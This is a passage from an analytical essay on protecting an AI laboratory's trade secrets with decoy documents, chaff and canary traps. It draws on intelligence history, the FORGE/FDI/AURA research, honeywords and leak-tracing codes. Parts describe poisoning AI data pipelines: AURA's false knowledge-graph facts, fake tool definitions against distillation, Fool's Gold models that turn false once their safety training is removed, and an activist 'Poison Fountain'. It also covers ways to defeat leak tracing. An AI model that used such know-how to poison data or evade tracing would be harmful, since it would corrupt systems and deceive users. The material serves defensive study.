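In 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer whom French intelligence called Farewell, began passing France documents that showed what the Soviet Union had been stealing from Western industry and what it still wanted. France shared them with the United States. Gus Weiss, who worked for the National Security Council, described what happened next in *The Farewell Dossier* (1996), an article in a CIA journal.

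Weiss wrote that he proposed letting the Soviets have the items on their list, altered to pass inspection and fail later. According to him, altered computer chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline, and faulty plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory.

The scheme had two advantages over most decoys. The Americans didn't have to reveal which technologies mattered, because the Soviets had already chosen them. Weiss also thought the scheme would help the Americans even if the KGB discovered it, because the Soviets would then distrust everything they had stolen, including the genuine items.

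These claims rest largely on the account of a participant who had reason to think well of the plan. The most famous claim, that sabotaged control software caused a huge explosion on a Siberian pipeline in 1982, has even weaker support. Thomas Reed, another former National Security Council official, made it in *At the Abyss* (2004). Weiss's article mentions the turbines but no explosion, and a former KGB officer from the region denied Reed's story. The case is good evidence of how the Americans planned the deception but much weaker evidence of the damage it did.

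### Blueprints for Iran

Operation Merlin was a CIA plan to give Iran flawed drawings of a firing set, the device that triggers the explosives in a nuclear weapon. The CIA hoped Iranian engineers would waste years on a design that could not work. In early 2000, a Russian nuclear engineer who had moved to the United States delivered the drawings on the CIA's behalf, leaving them at an Iranian diplomatic mission in Vienna.

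The journalist James Risen made the operation public in *State of War* (2006). In his account, the engineer noticed something wrong with the drawings soon after the CIA showed them to him. He then added his own letter, hinting to the Iranians that the design had a problem and offering to help. Risen argued that Iran could have found the flaw, discarded it, and learned from the rest.

Risen relied on unnamed sources. In 2015 a jury convicted Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer who had worked on the operation, of disclosing information about it. CIA witnesses at the trial disputed Risen's claim that the plan was reckless and botched. There is no public proof that the drawings helped or delayed Iran. Both sides had a stake in how the public saw the operation, so neither account of the engineer's role is neutral.

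The method has the same weakness whichever account is right. The drawings had to look genuine to weapons engineers, so most of their content had to be sound. If a single flaw protects a design, anyone who finds the flaw has the design. The go-between had to be an expert to be credible, and experts were the people most likely to find the flaw.

### A nerve agent that did not work

From 1959, an American army sergeant, Joseph Cassidy, pretended to spy for the Soviet Union while working for the FBI. The operation, called Shocker, lasted more than twenty years. David Wise described it in *Cassidy's Run* (2000), drawing on interviews with participants, including Cassidy.

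According to Wise, Cassidy passed the Soviets thousands of documents. Many were genuine, because a spy who delivers only worthless material soon loses his employers' trust. In the 1960s the Americans mixed in false reports that they had succeeded with a nerve agent called GJ, which their chemists had failed to make stable enough for a weapon. The aim was to make Soviet chemists waste effort on it too.

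Wise suggested that the plan may have backfired. Soviet chemists later developed a new family of nerve agents, the Novichoks, and the false reports of an American breakthrough may have encouraged that work. This is an inference from the order of events. The Soviet Union already had a large chemical weapons programme and its own reasons to expand it, and nobody has shown that the GJ documents changed its plans.

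If Wise is right, the decoy did harm even though it contained no usable recipe. A report of success gives a rival reason to invest, because it makes the rival think that the goal is reachable and that an enemy has already reached it. A rival who works hard on a false lead may then make a real discovery in a related area.

### How much truth a decoy needs

The AI laboratory would meet the same dilemma. It could write several false versions of its three-part technique.

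| What the laboratory changes | What a thief still learns | How the decoy is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Only the loss: errors on hard documents count for less over time, not more | Difficulty grading and ordering are worth paying for | The thief tries other weightings |
| The loss and the schedule | The grades measure difficulty | The thief tries other uses of the grades |
| All three: the filter sorts by topic | That the order of documents may matter | The false version doesn't explain other stolen clues, or leads the thief to try other orderings |

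The first version would look the most convincing, since two of its three parts are true and fit the budget and the folder names. It would also reveal the most. If the thief thinks the weight on hard documents can only rise, fall or stay constant, and a falling weight gives disappointing results, the thief would need to try at most two more kinds of run to find the right one.

A decoy that changes every detail reveals less about the real method, but it must be consistent with whatever else the thief has. A clue that grading documents is expensive would cast doubt on a decoy describing a filter that sorts by topic, because a cheap program can do that. As in the Shocker case, a decoy could also prompt real research. A rival who reads a memo claiming that topic order cut the computing bill by a third might test every kind of order, including difficulty.

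Language models make decoy files easier to write, but the details that make a decoy convincing can still reveal real information. Liebowitz and colleagues were concerned that a model trained further on an organisation's real documents might reproduce sensitive information in its decoys. Weinberg's method deliberately puts real service names and database addresses into false passwords to make them convincing, and an adversary could use each of these details to help piece together a secret.

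Whoever writes the decoy also has to know enough of the secret to avoid describing it by accident. If the laboratory gives the job to its shared assistant, it must either tell the assistant the secret it was trying to protect or risk a decoy that happens to be true.

A misleading decoy is easier to justify when it has to work only briefly. Operation Bodyguard, the Allied deception before the Normandy landings of 1944, used dummy vehicles, false radio traffic and double agents to suggest attacks elsewhere. It didn't matter that the Germans would eventually learn the truth. A training technique may need protection for a year or more, but a well-funded rival could test a stolen recipe within weeks and discover that it was false.

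Deceiving someone with a false document is also easier when the defender knows who will read it and what they already have, as the Americans did with the Soviet shopping list. The laboratory could get some of that knowledge from its alarm decoys. Once an alert has identified an intruder, the laboratory can give false files to that person alone, as Stoll did. Leaving a false recipe on the shared drive is a worse choice, because the schedule team and its AI agents will probably read it before a thief does.

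## Chaff, or hiding the true version among false ones

On the night of 24 July 1943, British bombers on their way to Hamburg dropped bundles of foil-coated paper strips, each about half the wavelength of the German gun-laying radar. Echoes from the strips filled the radar screens with thousands of false aircraft. The British lost 12 of 791 bombers, a much lower rate than on earlier raids against the city. They called the strips Window, but the American name, chaff, lasted.

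The German operators could still see the bombers' echoes among those from the foil, but they could no longer tell which to follow. Chaff can stop a reader who knows that nearly everything in front of him is false, whereas a cover story or a false recipe works only if he believes one particular falsehood.

The British held Window back for more than a year, partly because they feared that the Germans would copy it and drop foil over Britain, where British radar operators would have been just as helpless. A laboratory that hides its training recipe among false ones has a similar worry, because the false recipes could also mislead its own staff, some of whom need to find the true one every day.

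### One in N + 1

Suppose the laboratory stores ten versions of its recipe, nine of them false, and a thief copies all ten. If the thief has no reason to favour any version, each has a one in ten chance of being the true one. With N equally plausible fakes, the chance is 1/(N + 1).

Chaff protects less when the thief has a clue that fits the true version better than the fakes. For example, if the true recipe and nine fakes look equally likely at first, and the thief then sees a budget line that is five times as probable under the true recipe as under each fake, the odds on the true recipe rise from 1:9 to 5:9, and its probability from 10% to 36%.

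The formula also works in reverse, as a way to grade imperfect fakes. If readers find the true version a third of the time, the fakes protect it only as well as two perfect ones would, even if there are fifty of them.

The formula covers only the choice between versions. As with a partly true decoy, the thief also learns whatever all the versions have in common.

### Rivest's packets

In the 1990s the US government restricted the export of encryption software and wanted a way to obtain the keys. In *Chaffing and Winnowing* (1998), the MIT cryptographer Ronald Rivest showed that people could keep a message secret without encrypting it. "Winnowing" is the farming term for separating grain from chaff.

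The sender and the receiver share a secret key. The sender cuts the message into numbered packets and attaches to each a message authentication code, a number computed from the packet's serial number, its contents and the key. Programs already used such codes to check that nobody had tampered with a message. Then the sender mixes in false packets with the same serial numbers, believable contents and random codes. This is Rivest's example:

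| Serial number | True packet | Its code | False packet | Its code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hi Bob | 465231 | Hi Larry | 532105 |
| 2 | Meet me at | 782290 | I'll call you at | 793122 |
| 3 | 7PM | 344287 | 6PM | 891231 |
| 4 | Love-Alice | 312265 | Yours-Susan | 553419 |

Bob's computer recomputes each code with the key and throws away the packets whose codes don't match, as it would with damaged packets. An eavesdropper sees all eight packets unencrypted but cannot check any of the codes, and the order of the packets doesn't show which are real. A random 64-bit code has about one chance in 10^19 of being valid, so the sender can give the false packets random codes without worrying that one will pass.

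The eight packets can form sixteen messages, but the eavesdropper has a better than one in sixteen chance of picking the true one. If he knows that the line belongs to Bob, he can discard "Hi Larry", which leaves eight. He also learns that something happens at six or seven in the evening, even if he can't tell which time is right.

Rivest saw that the contents of packets could reveal which ones were chaff, so he proposed making each packet too small for its contents to give anything away. Each true packet carries a single bit, and the sender adds a false packet with the same serial number and the opposite bit. The stream then contains every possible message of that length, and only the codes identify the real one. This achieves the ideal case in practice, but the sender must transmit about 200 bits for each bit of message, because each packet is about 100 bits long and the chaff doubles the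 total.

He also described a more efficient version. The sender first scrambles the whole message, without a key, so that nobody can unscramble any part without having all of it. The packets can then be large, and the chaff can be random data, because the true packets look random too. A million-bit message makes about a thousand blocks of 1,024 bits. If the sender adds a hundred false blocks, an eavesdropper has to find the one correct selection among more than 10^140.

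Chaff can hide single bits because a bit has no context, and scrambled blocks because a block is useless alone. Documents have neither property. The sentences of a recipe have to agree with each other and with whatever else the reader has seen, and a rival can learn a lot from the sentence "the grades measure difficulty" without ever finding the rest of the recipe.

Two details of Rivest's scheme matter for the laboratory. First, making chaff does not require the key. In one of his scenarios, an internet provider called Charles adds false packets to a conversation between Alice and Bob, who never asked for secrecy. But if each packet holds one bit, Charles has to read each true bit to add its opposite, so he sees the secret even without the key. Second, the stream can carry several genuine messages, each with its own key. If the police force the sender to give up a key, the sender can hand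 over one that picks out a harmless message.

### Fake versions of technical documents

*FORGE* (Chakraborty, Jajodia and colleagues, 2019) assumes that hackers will sooner or later get into any large organisation. For every real document, the program writes a set of similar fakes, so that a thief must read the whole set closely to find the real one. It maps how the concepts in the document connect, then replaces some of them with others from an ontology, a structured catalogue of a field's terms and the relations between them. A test with 20 people found the fakes believable. But experts have to build the catalogue, and most specialised fields don't have one.

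*Using Word Embeddings to Deter Intellectual Property Theft* (Abdibayev, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes WE-FORGE, a program that works without the catalogue. It learns from thousands of documents in the field which words appear in similar contexts, groups those words together, and replaces a noun with another from its group. It chooses the noun and the substitute together, because an important noun is a poor choice if every available substitute looks implausible. According to Dartmouth's *Cybersecurity Researchers Build a Better ‘Canary Trap’*, a patent can contain over 1,000 concepts with up to 20 possible replacements each. The article's title is a little misleading, since a canary trap normally identifies who leaked a copy, which WE-FORGE is not built to do. It is meant to waste the thief's time and leave him unsure even when he has picked the right document.

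WE-FORGE replaces single nouns without looking at the sentence around them. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Fake Document Infilling for Cyber Deception*, gave the job to a language model, GPT-2, with extra training on documents of the same kind. Their method, FDI, works in four steps:

1. It leaves the title and the first sentence alone, so that the fake stays on its subject.
2. It scores the phrases in the rest by how often, and with which other words, they occur, and discards the lowest-scoring 40%.
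3. It blanks out phrases from what is left, and sometimes whole sentences, until about a fifth of the text is gone.
4. The model fills the blanks using the text on both sides, with a penalty on the original words so that it doesn't simply restore them.

One abstract about reconstructing images from scans contained the phrase "an approximate solution with a sparse representation". WE-FORGE changed "solution" to "strategy", which protects almost nothing, while FDI produced "a similar estimate for missing patches". WE-FORGE did even worse on news stories, where it could turn President Joe Biden into "President Joe Trump".

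More than 40 computer science students then tried to pick the original out of four versions, three of them fakes written by one of the programs. They were right 66% of the time when the fakes came from FDI and 88% of the time when they came from WE-FORGE, compared with 25% for guessing. The last column of the table converts each result into the number of perfect fakes that would have protected the original equally well.

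| Who tried to find the original | Fakes for each original | Success by guessing | Actual success | Worth this many perfect fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, WE-FORGE's own test | 12 | 7.7% | 23% | 3.3 |
| Computer science graduate students, WE-FORGE's own test | 12 | 7.7% | 31% | 2.2 |
| Students in the FDI test, fakes by WE-FORGE | 3 | 25% | 88% | 0.1 |
| Same students, fakes by plain GPT-2 | 3 | 25% | 67% | 0.5 |
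| Same students, fakes by FDI | 3 | 25% | 66% | 0.5 |

Plain GPT-2 wrote a new body from only the title and first sentence. It fooled the students as often as FDI did, so most of the gain over WE-FORGE seems to come from using a language model at all. FDI did better than plain GPT-2 on patents (64% against 77%, where lower is better) and worse on news (74% against 62%). FDI's advantage is that its fakes stay closer to the original, which is useful because hiding a document requires versions of that document. In a second test, where students knew which text was real, they rated 61% of FDI's fakes as moderately altered, while GPT-2 tended to produce a different article.

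None of these numbers is very reliable. WE-FORGE did far better in its developers' own test than in its successors' test. The tests used different documents, and a fully automatic comparison leaves out the normal step in which a document's author checks WE-FORGE's substitutions and can type in better ones. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that too few of their students judged the same texts to measure whether they agreed. GPT-2 was also an old model by 2022, and current models would write much better fakes, though thieves can also use current models to read them.

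The tests measured only whether readers could find the original, and a thief may not need to find it. WE-FORGE sorts the concepts in each document by importance and leaves the most important group unchanged, because altering it would make the fakes too easy to spot. FDI keeps the title. If the laboratory ran its recipe through either program, every version might be called "Ordering training documents by difficulty", so even a fake could reveal the main idea.

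A thief can also compare the copies with one another. Suppose nine fakes each change a different, randomly chosen fifth of the recipe. At any given point, about eight of the ten copies would have the true wording, so a majority vote would recover most of the original without anyone deciding which copy is real. WE-FORGE's settings required each selected concept to change in at least two of four fakes, which can leave the true term in three copies out of five. To prevent this, the defender would have to change the same passages in every fake, each time differently, but the thief could then tell from those passages where the secret is.

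*HoneyCode* (2021) describes a program that generates whole software projects with realistic file names and code but no real intellectual property. The projects therefore cannot leak a real design, but they also cannot pass for versions of one.

Staff still have to find the real document. FORGE and WE-FORGE solve this as Rivest did, by putting an authentication code in every version, real or fake, which authorised users can check with their keys.

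### AURA and the poisoned database

A false database entry doesn't need to be as convincing as a fake document, which a reader may study for an hour, if the thief's software reads the entry and nobody checks it. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) built a system called AURA on this idea in *Making Theft Useless*.

It protects a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, such as "Titanic, directed by, James Cameron". Companies connect these graphs to language models, so that when a user asks a question, a search program retrieves the relevant facts and the model answers from them. A drug company might hold years of research on compounds, genes and diseases in such a graph. Someone who steals it can connect it to a model on his own machines. The owner would never see the answers, so he could not recognise a hidden watermark in them. Encrypting the whole graph would protect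 it, but the owner's system would have to decrypt large parts of it for every question.

AURA adds false facts to the graph in advance, in four stages.

AURA first chooses where to put the false facts. It looks for the smallest set of items such that every fact in the graph involves at least one of them (a minimum vertex cover). False facts attached to those items can then turn up beside any true fact. Finding the exact minimum becomes impractical above roughly 150,000 items, so AURA uses an approximation for larger graphs.

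AURA then generates candidates in two ways. A model trained to predict missing links generates plausible but false connections, for example that Martin Scorsese directed *Titanic*. A language model generates false items, such as a film called *Sinking of the Lusitania*, and AURA gives each one all the connections of the real item it imitates.

In the third stage, AURA tests each candidate by adding it to the graph, running queries, and measuring how much the answers change in meaning. For each chosen item, it keeps the candidate that changes the answers most.

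Finally it attaches an encrypted flag, 1 for false and 0 for true, to every item and link, in a field with an ordinary name such as "remark". The owner's system retrieves facts as usual, decrypts their flags, and discards the false ones before passing the rest to the language model. If each value always encrypted to the same string, a thief would find only two strings and could sort the graph into two groups. The encryption therefore has to give a different result each time, as the paper's security proof assumes.

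Wang and colleagues tested AURA on four public datasets with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two small open language models. Without the key, the systems wrongly answered 94% to 96% of the questions they had answered correctly from the clean graph. With the key, every answer matched the original system's. Decrypting a flag took about a hundredth of a millisecond. The total time per question rose by 1% to 3% on three datasets and by 14% on the largest, from 4.20 to 4.79 seconds.

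They also tried to remove the false facts from the stolen graph. A program that looked for oddly connected items found 4.1% of them, one that looked for facts inconsistent with their neighbours found 3.3%, and a third that combined both approaches removed 5.5%. The strongest attack used a model trained on the original, clean graph, which no thief would have. It removed only 19.8% of the false facts, and the thief's system still failed on 82.3% of questions afterwards.

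These results show strong protection against a thief who uses the stolen graph and trusts it, but it is less clear whether they hold against a competent rival.

The paper assumes that the thief won't have experts clean up the stolen graph, because a thief with a team of domain experts could build his own and would have no reason to steal one. This is hard to accept for a technique like the laboratory's. The most likely thief is another AI laboratory, which has the experts, and they can usually check a claim with much less work than it took to discover.

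The definition of failure also makes the defence look stronger than it is, because it includes answers that contain the true fact along with a false one. On the film dataset, these mixed answers made up 56.6% of failures, while 24.7% were completely wrong and 18.7% were refusals. For example, the film *Addicted* is a drama and thriller, and the thief's system, which lacked the key, gave its genre as thriller, drama and comedy. Counting both the mixed answers and the few that stayed correct, the system still produced the true fact for roughly 59% of the questions. Mixed answers would ruin an automatic product, but a research team would see two or three possibilities, one of them right, and could often test each one.

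The models had probably read about many of these films in training. According to the paper, they sometimes used this knowledge to pick the true release year, even though they were instructed to use only the retrieved facts. They couldn't do this with a company's private data, so AURA might do better there. But it might do worse against a real thief, because the models were not told that some facts were false or asked to weigh one against another. They are also well behind the best models of late 2026, and a thief will choose a better one.

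AURA needs a lot of chaff. The paper describes adding a minimal number of false facts, but on the film data AURA added 252,145 false facts to 134,741 true ones, making nearly two thirds of the protected graph false.

### Decoy passwords and decoy model parts

In 2013 Rivest returned to chaff in *Honeywords*, written with Ari Juels. Websites store passwords in scrambled form, but a thief who steals the file can often work them out. Juels and Rivest proposed storing twenty passwords for each user, nineteen of them false. A separate, well-guarded computer stores only the position of the real password in each list. A thief who unscrambles the file has to guess which password is real, and if he tries a false one, the separate computer raises an alarm.

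Under the formula, the thief should succeed 5% of the time. Ding Wang and colleagues tested this on 104 million real passwords in *A Security Analysis of Honeywords* (2018). A simple attacker who chose the most popular-looking option succeeded on the first try in 29% to 33% of cases, and an attacker who knew personal details about the user succeeded in 57% to 68%. Both did better than 5% because people choose passwords that have meaning, and the fakes lacked it.

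Honeywords still have an advantage over fake documents, because a thief who tries a false password can set off an alarm. The owner of a stolen recipe can't tell when the thief has tried a wrong version, so the thief can keep trying.

*Proteus* (2024), by Gao, Haghifam and colleagues, deals with a case in which the owner hands over the secret on purpose. A company may want an outside firm to make its neural network run faster without learning the network's valuable design. Proteus cuts the network's structure into pieces and hides each among realistic false ones. The outside firm speeds up all the pieces and returns them, and the owner picks out the real ones and reassembles the network. The paper puts the number of possible networks at up to 10^32. For example, 16 pieces, each hidden among 99 false ones, would give 100^16, or 10^32, possible networks.

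The count multiplies like this only if a correct guess about one piece doesn't help with the next. A model-reading program or a human expert may well see that two pieces belong together, so the paper also tested a trained classifier and manual inspection. It reports that neither identified the protected network.

### False data against people who copy AI systems

AI companies have an obvious motive to try chaff, because rivals can train a cheaper model on a better one's answers, sometimes without permission. This is called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Business Standard's *Anthropic-Alibaba dispute puts AI distillation under spotlight* reports a later accusation that Alibaba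 collected 28.8 million exchanges between April and June 2026, which Alibaba denies and nobody has independently verified. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) describes an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which is left out of their final answers.

There is little public evidence that companies answer this with false data. The best case came out in March 2026, when Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant, through a packaging mistake. *Inside Claude Code* reports that a company spokesperson confirmed the leak. The code contains a setting named for distillation, which the security company Trend Micro says is meant to insert fake tool definitions. A tool definition describes an action a model can request, such as reading a file. Someone who recorded this traffic to train a copy would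 teach the copy to rely on tools that don't exist.

The leaked code shows that Anthropic built such a measure, but not whether it worked or how often it ran. LocoreMind's *Security Deep Dive*, a third-party analysis, quotes the relevant lines. The program requests fake tools only when four conditions are all true, and one of them is a switch that Anthropic controls remotely and that is off by default. The program only sends the request. The code that inserts the false definitions runs on Anthropic's servers and did not leak.

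Chaff of this kind may do little harm to a determined copier. In a February 2026 letter to a congressional committee, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI said that Chinese companies now run the material they collect through several stages, including large-scale data cleaning. Such cleaning might catch a tool that never returns a result.

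The larger difficulty is that customers have no key for separating true answers from false ones. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that copiers also buy records of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts. To spoil those records, a company would have to give false answers to legitimate paying customers. Limiting the false answers to suspicious accounts helps only if the company can identify them, and customers it wrongly suspects will receive bad work without knowing why.

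One proposal avoids this problem by making the false content depend on what the attacker does. *Fool's Gold* (2026) studies models that anyone can download, which switch to falsified content once someone removes their safety training. The falsehoods are therefore not aimed at users who leave that training in place.

*Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes an activist project that asks website owners to hide links to faulty code where AI companies' data collectors will pick it up. The project aims to damage AI models in general, so it needs no way to spare legitimate ones.

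### A colleague without the key

Chaff therefore needs a key or something that does the same job, such as a code, an encrypted flag, a guarded computer or the owner's list of which pieces are real. Without one, the defender can't tell the real pieces from the false ones either, much as the British feared that chaff would blind the radar on their own coast.

An uncleared colleague doesn't have the key, so she can't tell the true version from the false ones. Suppose the laboratory's data catalogue gives ten explanations of the grades, nine of them false, and the woman on the schedule team needs to know whether she can safely cut the grade-5 documents short to save memory. If she picks an explanation at random, she will be wrong nine times out of ten. An honest refusal would serve her better than either chaff or a cover story. Unlike a cover story, the ten explanations also reveal that there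 is a secret, because they openly contradict each other.

The laboratory could give her her own key, as in Rivest's stream with several genuine messages. If her key picks out a harmless false explanation, she has a cover story, with all its problems. If it picks out only the true facts she needs for her work, she has an ordinary compartment, which access control could have provided without chaff. Chaff is useful when someone copies the entire catalogue and takes it beyond the reach of access control. While the catalogue stays in the laboratory, chaff makes her colleagues no safer and confuses them a fair amount.

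For an AI agent, the filter can sit between the database and the model, as it does in AURA, so that the agent never holds the key and cannot leak it. But the agent receives only true facts and can still combine them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an authorised insider could rebuild the graph by asking enough questions, and they rely on monitoring to detect so many requests. Detection would be harder with a research agent that asks thousands of questions a day in its normal work.

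Proteus suggests the only way to use chaff without deceiving an honest outsider. The firm that speeds up the network does the same work on every piece, so it does not need to know which ones are real. The laboratory could likewise ask its loss team for ten different ways of weighting errors and say openly that it will use only one. The team would waste nine tenths of its effort. It would also never learn which version went into the model, so it could not help find out why a training run went wrong.

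## Canary traps and the tracing of leaks

Chaff protects a document by surrounding it with false versions. In a canary trap, every recipient gets a version that reveals the whole secret, but each version is slightly different, and the defender records who received which. If a copy leaks, the defender can use these differences to identify whose it was.

A canary trap identifies the source of a leak but doesn't hide the information, and it works only if the defender sees what leaked. The defender usually does when the leak goes to a newspaper, but a rival laboratory that obtains a training recipe will use it quietly.

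Ars Technica's *Canadian election databases use "canary traps"* (2026) traces the name to Tom Clancy's 1980s thriller *Patriot Games*, in which the canary is whoever "sings". Spies have an older test called a barium meal, after the liquid patients swallow before an X-ray of the digestive tract. Peter Wright, who had worked for the British security service MI5, described it in *Spycatcher* (1987). The service would give a suspect information that nobody else had, then watch for signs that the Soviets knew it. The watching is the hard part, because it takes something like a tapped telephone or an agent on the other side. A barium meal also tests only one suspect at a time, while a canary trap covers everyone on the distribution list at once.

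### How many variations it takes

Former FBI agent Joe Navarro describes a simple canary trap in his book *Three Minutes to Doomsday*, in a passage quoted by the espionage website Code and Dagger. Two suspects get the same letter, except that one copy has a comma on the eighth line and the other has a semicolon. If the letter leaks, an informant on the other side only has to report which punctuation mark it contains to identify the leaker.

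Each additional detail that can take two forms doubles the number of distinct copies. Six such details give 64 copies and seven give 128, so a document with 96 recipients needs seven.

Clancy's hero also has 96 numbered copies, but he writes six versions of each summary paragraph and mixes them differently in each copy. He counts over a thousand combinations, which fits four paragraphs (6^4 = 1,296). He makes the paragraphs lurid so that reporters will quote them word for word, and he claims that two or three quoted paragraphs would identify the copy. Three paragraphs have 216 combinations, enough to identify it, but two have only 36, so on average two or three of the 96 recipients would share any given pair.

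Short quotations weaken every canary trap by leaving out some of the details that differ between copies. If seven details each have two versions and a leak includes only four of them, about six of 96 suspects remain.

Using the minimum number of details also leaves no room for error. If the laboratory used the choice between "roughly" and "about" as a mark, and a reporter changes one to the other, the seven marks give a different number. Since 96 of the 128 numbers belong to somebody, the mistake will probably incriminate an innocent person. Marking each detail in three places in the text and going with the majority would correct one such slip per detail, but would take 21 marks instead of seven.

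### Traps that worked and traps that failed

Coleen Rooney, the wife of the footballer Wayne Rooney, suspected that someone who followed her private Instagram account was selling stories about her to *The Sun*. She posted false stories, including one about a flooded basement, that only one account could see. After they appeared in the paper, she announced in October 2019 that the account was Rebekah Vardy's. This was a barium meal, because only one suspect received the false stories.

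Vardy sued for libel and lost in 2022. The judge found it likely that Vardy's agent, who had access to the account, had passed the stories on, and that Vardy knew and approved. Rooney's test had correctly identified the account but did not show who had used it.

The election agency of the Canadian province of Alberta set a true canary trap. It gives registered political parties a list of about three million voters and adds different fake names to each copy. In April 2026 a separatist group called the Centurion Project was running an online database in which people could look up voters' names and home addresses. Global News reported that the agency's lawyer told a court that investigators had matched fake names in the database to the copy given to the Republican Party of Alberta in 2025. According to an affidavit described by Tait and Scace in *Separatist leader accused of misusing Alberta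 electors list refuses to co-operate*, an official compiled 2,587 fake names and found 87 of them in the group's data. Those 87 corresponded to that party's copy, which makes coincidence very unlikely.

According to Elections Alberta's *Unauthorized Use of List of Electors* (2026), the agency received credible information on 27 April, and a judge granted an injunction three days later. But Tait and Scace report that a journalist had warned the agency on 31 March and an anonymous caller on 21 April. The election commissioner decided that neither tip justified an investigation, and the database stayed online. The agency blamed a 2025 change in the law that raised the standard of evidence it needed, an explanation the government disputes. A commentator in The Line, a Canadian publication, argued that the fake names should have made the complaint very easy to check.

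The fake names also showed only which copy had leaked. The agency's lawyer told the court he did not know whether someone in the party had handed the list over or someone else had picked it up from a desk. The party said it had given contractors access for party business, according to Western Standard's *Republican Party of Alberta gave third-party individuals access to electoral data*. The agency could not get the list back. It sent 566 letters ordering people to stop using the data, and 21 people had full copies, according to Global News' *Scope of how many people accessed leaked voter list may be incomplete* (2026). In November the provincial government fell back on access control, proposing to give the list to fewer parties and require a $100,000 deposit, according to Global News' *Alberta proposes new limits, penalties for provincial voter list after privacy breach* (2026).

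Elections Alberta announced in its *Message to Albertans from the Chief Electoral Officer* (2026) that it would also look for the fake names among petition signatures. A voter who does not exist cannot sign, so a fake name there would suggest that someone had copied names from the list.

A canary trap at Tesla failed before it could catch anyone. After a series of leaks in 2008, chief executive Elon Musk reportedly sent each employee a slightly different email asking them to sign a new confidentiality agreement. Tesla's general counsel then forwarded his own copy to the staff, who could discover the trap by comparing the two emails and now all had an identical copy they could leak safely. Musk said in 2022 that Tesla had once caught a leaker by putting either one or two spaces between the sentences of otherwise identical emails, though it is unclear whether he meant the same episode.

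### Two people who compare copies

Tesla's lawyer spoiled the trap by accident, but two recipients who suspect a trap can do so deliberately by comparing their copies, since any difference is a mark. Merging copies to remove or alter the marks is called collusion, and it can hide the culprits or even frame an innocent recipient.

A laboratory can number the recipients of a memo and encode each number in binary by choosing between two acceptable wordings at each of seven places in the text.

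| Copy | Places 1 to 4 | Place 5 | Place 6 | Place 7 | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient 5 | 0000 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Recipient 6 | 0000 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Merged | 0000 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Recipients 5 and 6 find two differences between their copies. They take the wording at place 6 from one copy and at place 7 from the other, which reproduces the copy sent to recipient 4, who knows nothing about it.

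Dan Boneh and James Shaw worked out how to resist this in *Collusion-Secure Fingerprinting for Digital Data* (1998). They assumed that colluders can change a mark only where their copies differ, because they can't see the others. The defender can then arrange the marks so that any merged copy still points to someone who helped to make it. Here is a version for three recipients:

| Recipient | Block A | Block B |
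|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1111 | 1111 |
| 2 | 0000 | 1111 |
| 3 | 0000 | 0000 |

The laboratory scatters the eight marks through the memo in an order that only it knows. A 1 in block A can have come only from recipient 1, and a 0 in block B only from recipient 3. Recipient 2 is harder to identify. If recipients 1 and 3 collude without her, they find eight differences but can't tell which belong to which block, so any mixture they choose will have about the same share of 1s in both blocks. A leaked copy with mostly 0s in block A and mostly 1s in block B points to recipient 2, because hers is the only copy in which the blocks differ.

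Four marks per block are too few to rule out luck, so a real code needs much longer blocks. Boneh and Shaw also proved that once two people may collude, no code can always identify a guilty one with certainty. The defender has to accept a small chance of error and add marks to reduce it. In Boneh and Shaw's general design, the number of marks grows with the fourth power of the number of colluders.

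In *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes* (2003), Gábor Tardos gave a code in which the number of marks needed grows only with the square of the number of colluders, and showed that no code can do fundamentally better. For each mark, the defender secretly chooses how common it will be, then gives it to recipients at random at that rate. When a copy leaks, the defender scores each recipient against the marks in it. If a tenth of recipients have a mark that appears in the leaked copy, each of them gains 3 points and everyone else loses a third of a point. An innocent recipient's score averages zero, since 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × ⅓ = 0, while the colluders' scores climb because the leaked copy was made from theirs.

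The square comes from comparing the colluders' scores with the chance variation in innocent people's scores. The group's total score grows in proportion to the number of marks, m, and its c members share it, so each scores around m/c. Innocent people's scores vary around zero by around √m. For the colluders to stand out, m/c must be well above √m, so m must be well above c².

Tardos's formula requires 100 × c² × k marks to catch c colluders, where k depends on the risk the defender accepts of accusing an innocent person. With 96 recipients and a 1 in 1,000 chance of accusing anyone innocent, k is 12, so catching two colluders takes 4,800 marks and catching four takes 19,200. Laarhoven and de Weger later cut the number of marks to about 5% of Tardos's for large groups of colluders, with less saving for small groups.

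A film has millions of pixels in which to hide marks, but a twenty-page memo might have only a few hundred places where two wordings would do equally well. Those can be enough to identify a lone leaker, but they are too few for Tardos's code to protect against even two people who compare their copies.

Comparing versions of a document can also reveal what its author was worried about. In August 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, the physicist Henry Smyth's official account of the atomic bomb project. The first edition included a sentence about an unforeseen "poisoning" effect that had nearly stopped the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, because a product of the reaction was absorbing the neutrons that kept it going. Princeton University Press left that sentence out of the edition it published weeks later. By a common account, the Russian translation included it, so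 someone in the Soviet Union had compared the two editions and noticed the deletion.

The Soviets also had spies in the project and may have known about the effect already, so the deletion may have done the Americans little harm. But it is relevant to where the marks go in a canary trap, because if the laboratory varies only the paragraphs about its loss function, two people who compare copies will learn which paragraphs matter.

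### Marks in the wording and marks in the facts

Boneh, Shaw and Tardos assumed that colluders don't change any part that looks the same in all their copies. Someone who rewrites the whole memo breaks that assumption with only one copy. Changing every sentence used to be tedious, but a language model now does it in seconds.

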